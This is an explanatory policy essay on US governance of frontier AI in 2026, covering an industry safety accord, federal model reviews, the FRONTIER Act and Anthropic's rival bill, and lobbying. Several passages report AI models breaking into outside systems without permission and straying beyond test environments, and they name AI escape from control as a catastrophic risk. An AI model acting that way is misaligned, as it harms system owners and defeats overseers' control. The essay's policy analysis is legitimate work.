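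The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies has no fines. It calls for four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team to test them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also calls on companies to make sure that their models don't break into other people's systems. Three signatories had already disclosed related incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed models that strayed beyond their test environments.

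The September text gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Auditors also have reason to be lenient, because they depend on the companies for their contracts. Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models but aren't among the six signatories.

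The US government also reviews some models before release. In August, Fortune (2026) described an unpublished federal framework for these reviews. It reportedly allows 30 days for a review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. The framework would therefore also restrict internal use, which rules on public release do not cover. Makers of downloadable models were unsure whether they could submit them for review.

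### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace much of this with a national law. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. House leaders referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress has been slow with AI legislation generally. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

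The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows how the bill's duties grow with a company's size. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed outside evaluator continuous access to its records. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because a company could defend a dangerous model by predicting enormous benefits.

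The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines this as a material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime by the AI itself, or its escape from control. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days, which would deter even a very large firm.

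Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on such grounds only through these orders. That would rule out the kind of informal pressure the White House used in 2026, and a company that disagreed could ask for a hearing and then go to court. The bill addresses some of Patel's fears of abuse, although the Secretary, not a judge, would decide whether to renew an order. Placing the regulator in a department that exists to promote American business could also repeat the old atomic commission's conflict of interest.

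On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. It uses a similar measure of danger, more than 50 people killed or injured or over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act:

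| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, which the company can challenge | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court first |
| Updating the rules | The department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks | The department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
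| State laws on frontier AI | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them, and states also can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. Anthropic's bill would thus write into law the double standard for acts and omissions that Sunstein and Vermeule criticise.

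Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, given how the Pentagon has treated it. But the FRONTIER Act already limits abuse by making orders expire and letting companies challenge them. Requiring the government to win in court first adds some protection for the company but causes delay, which could be disastrous if someone might publish or steal the weights. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft bill with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic later called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

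A new Congress will probably decide what happens to these proposals. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is now possible but doesn't expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. The president can veto any bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) presents the veto as a reason for the two parties to settle on a modest law. Londono wrote it for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation.

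That may be the most likely outcome, but a modest federal law that overrode state ones could leave the country with fewer rules than it has now. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, praises its uniform standards as better than "a fifty-state patchwork". Uniform rules save companies trouble, but their effect on safety depends on how strict they are and whether officials can update them.

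### Are companies harder to bind than states?

Companies know more about their models than any regulator does. Most of the public evidence about models escaping from tests in 2026 came from the companies' own disclosures, and even Britain's well-funded testers need the companies' permission to examine a model. Regulators can hire experts, but companies pay far more. Nuclear regulators also depended on industry expertise, and they coped by making the applicant prove that a reactor was safe. No American law in force requires AI developers to prove the same about their models.

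Companies can also lobby the people who write the rules, much more openly than a foreign government can. A draft of the president's order on AI security, which Politico published in May, would have given officials 90 days to examine a frontier model. According to PPC Land, Trump delayed signing after industry and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected, and the final order allowed 30 days. The day after the order came out, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The RAISE Act lost its strongest clause in a similar way. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

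These examples show that companies can soften rules before they take effect, but not that they can defy a law once it exists. Companies also don't always lobby for weaker rules, since the chemical companies supported inspections.

Developers' threat to move abroad is less convincing. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres, reliable electricity, scarce engineers and access to rich customers. Moving its headquarters would provide none of these, and the European rules apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it is based. A company can withhold models from one market, as Meta did with some of its models in Europe in 2024, but few could afford to give up both Europe and the United States. Publishing a model's weights is a more serious way to escape control.

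States can resist arms control far more easily than companies can resist national law. North Korea was able to expel its inspectors and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no court could force it to comply. A company can't opt out of the law of the country where it operates, and courts can fine it, seize its records and jail its executives. There are also few frontier developers, and their largest data centres are visible from space. The OPCW can keep track of some 5,000 chemical sites, so a competent agency should be able to supervise a dozen AI companies.

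A government that wants to control its AI companies can therefore do so more easily than it could control another state, but giving it a reason to want this is difficult. In 2026 the American government relied on the companies it would have to control for economic growth, military software and its lead over China. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A treaty with China could strengthen the American government's motive, since it would have to answer to Beijing if its companies cheated, and those companies would know that their Chinese rivals faced the same limits.

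Domestic law also leaves a gap that only an agreement between states could fill. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If the federal government restrained OpenAI and Anthropic but then built a more dangerous system in a military laboratory, the law on private developers would have worked as intended without making the world safer.

### One person's decision

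Regardless of the law, someone inside each company decides when a model is ready. Gibbons compares this with the president's sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and thinks the comparison is useful mainly because it shows the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uneasy about leaving the decision to one person.

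Company heads have more people around them than a president with minutes to respond to an attack. They have boards, investors and safety teams, and weeks or months to think. In practice, these checks may not restrain them much. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the voting power at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. According to a *New York Times* investigation cited by Basu, OpenAI executives disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

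The accord's independent board committee would be a partial check on the chief executive, because its members would hear directly from the auditors and be responsible for getting problems fixed. But the accord doesn't let them veto releases, and shareholders or fellow directors who side with the chief executive may be able to remove them. The FRONTIER Act would let an evaluator report an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours without the chief executive's consent. A legislature could go further and require a second approval, from a regulator or a protected safety officer, before a company trained or released its most powerful models, while still letting an executive refuse to release one.
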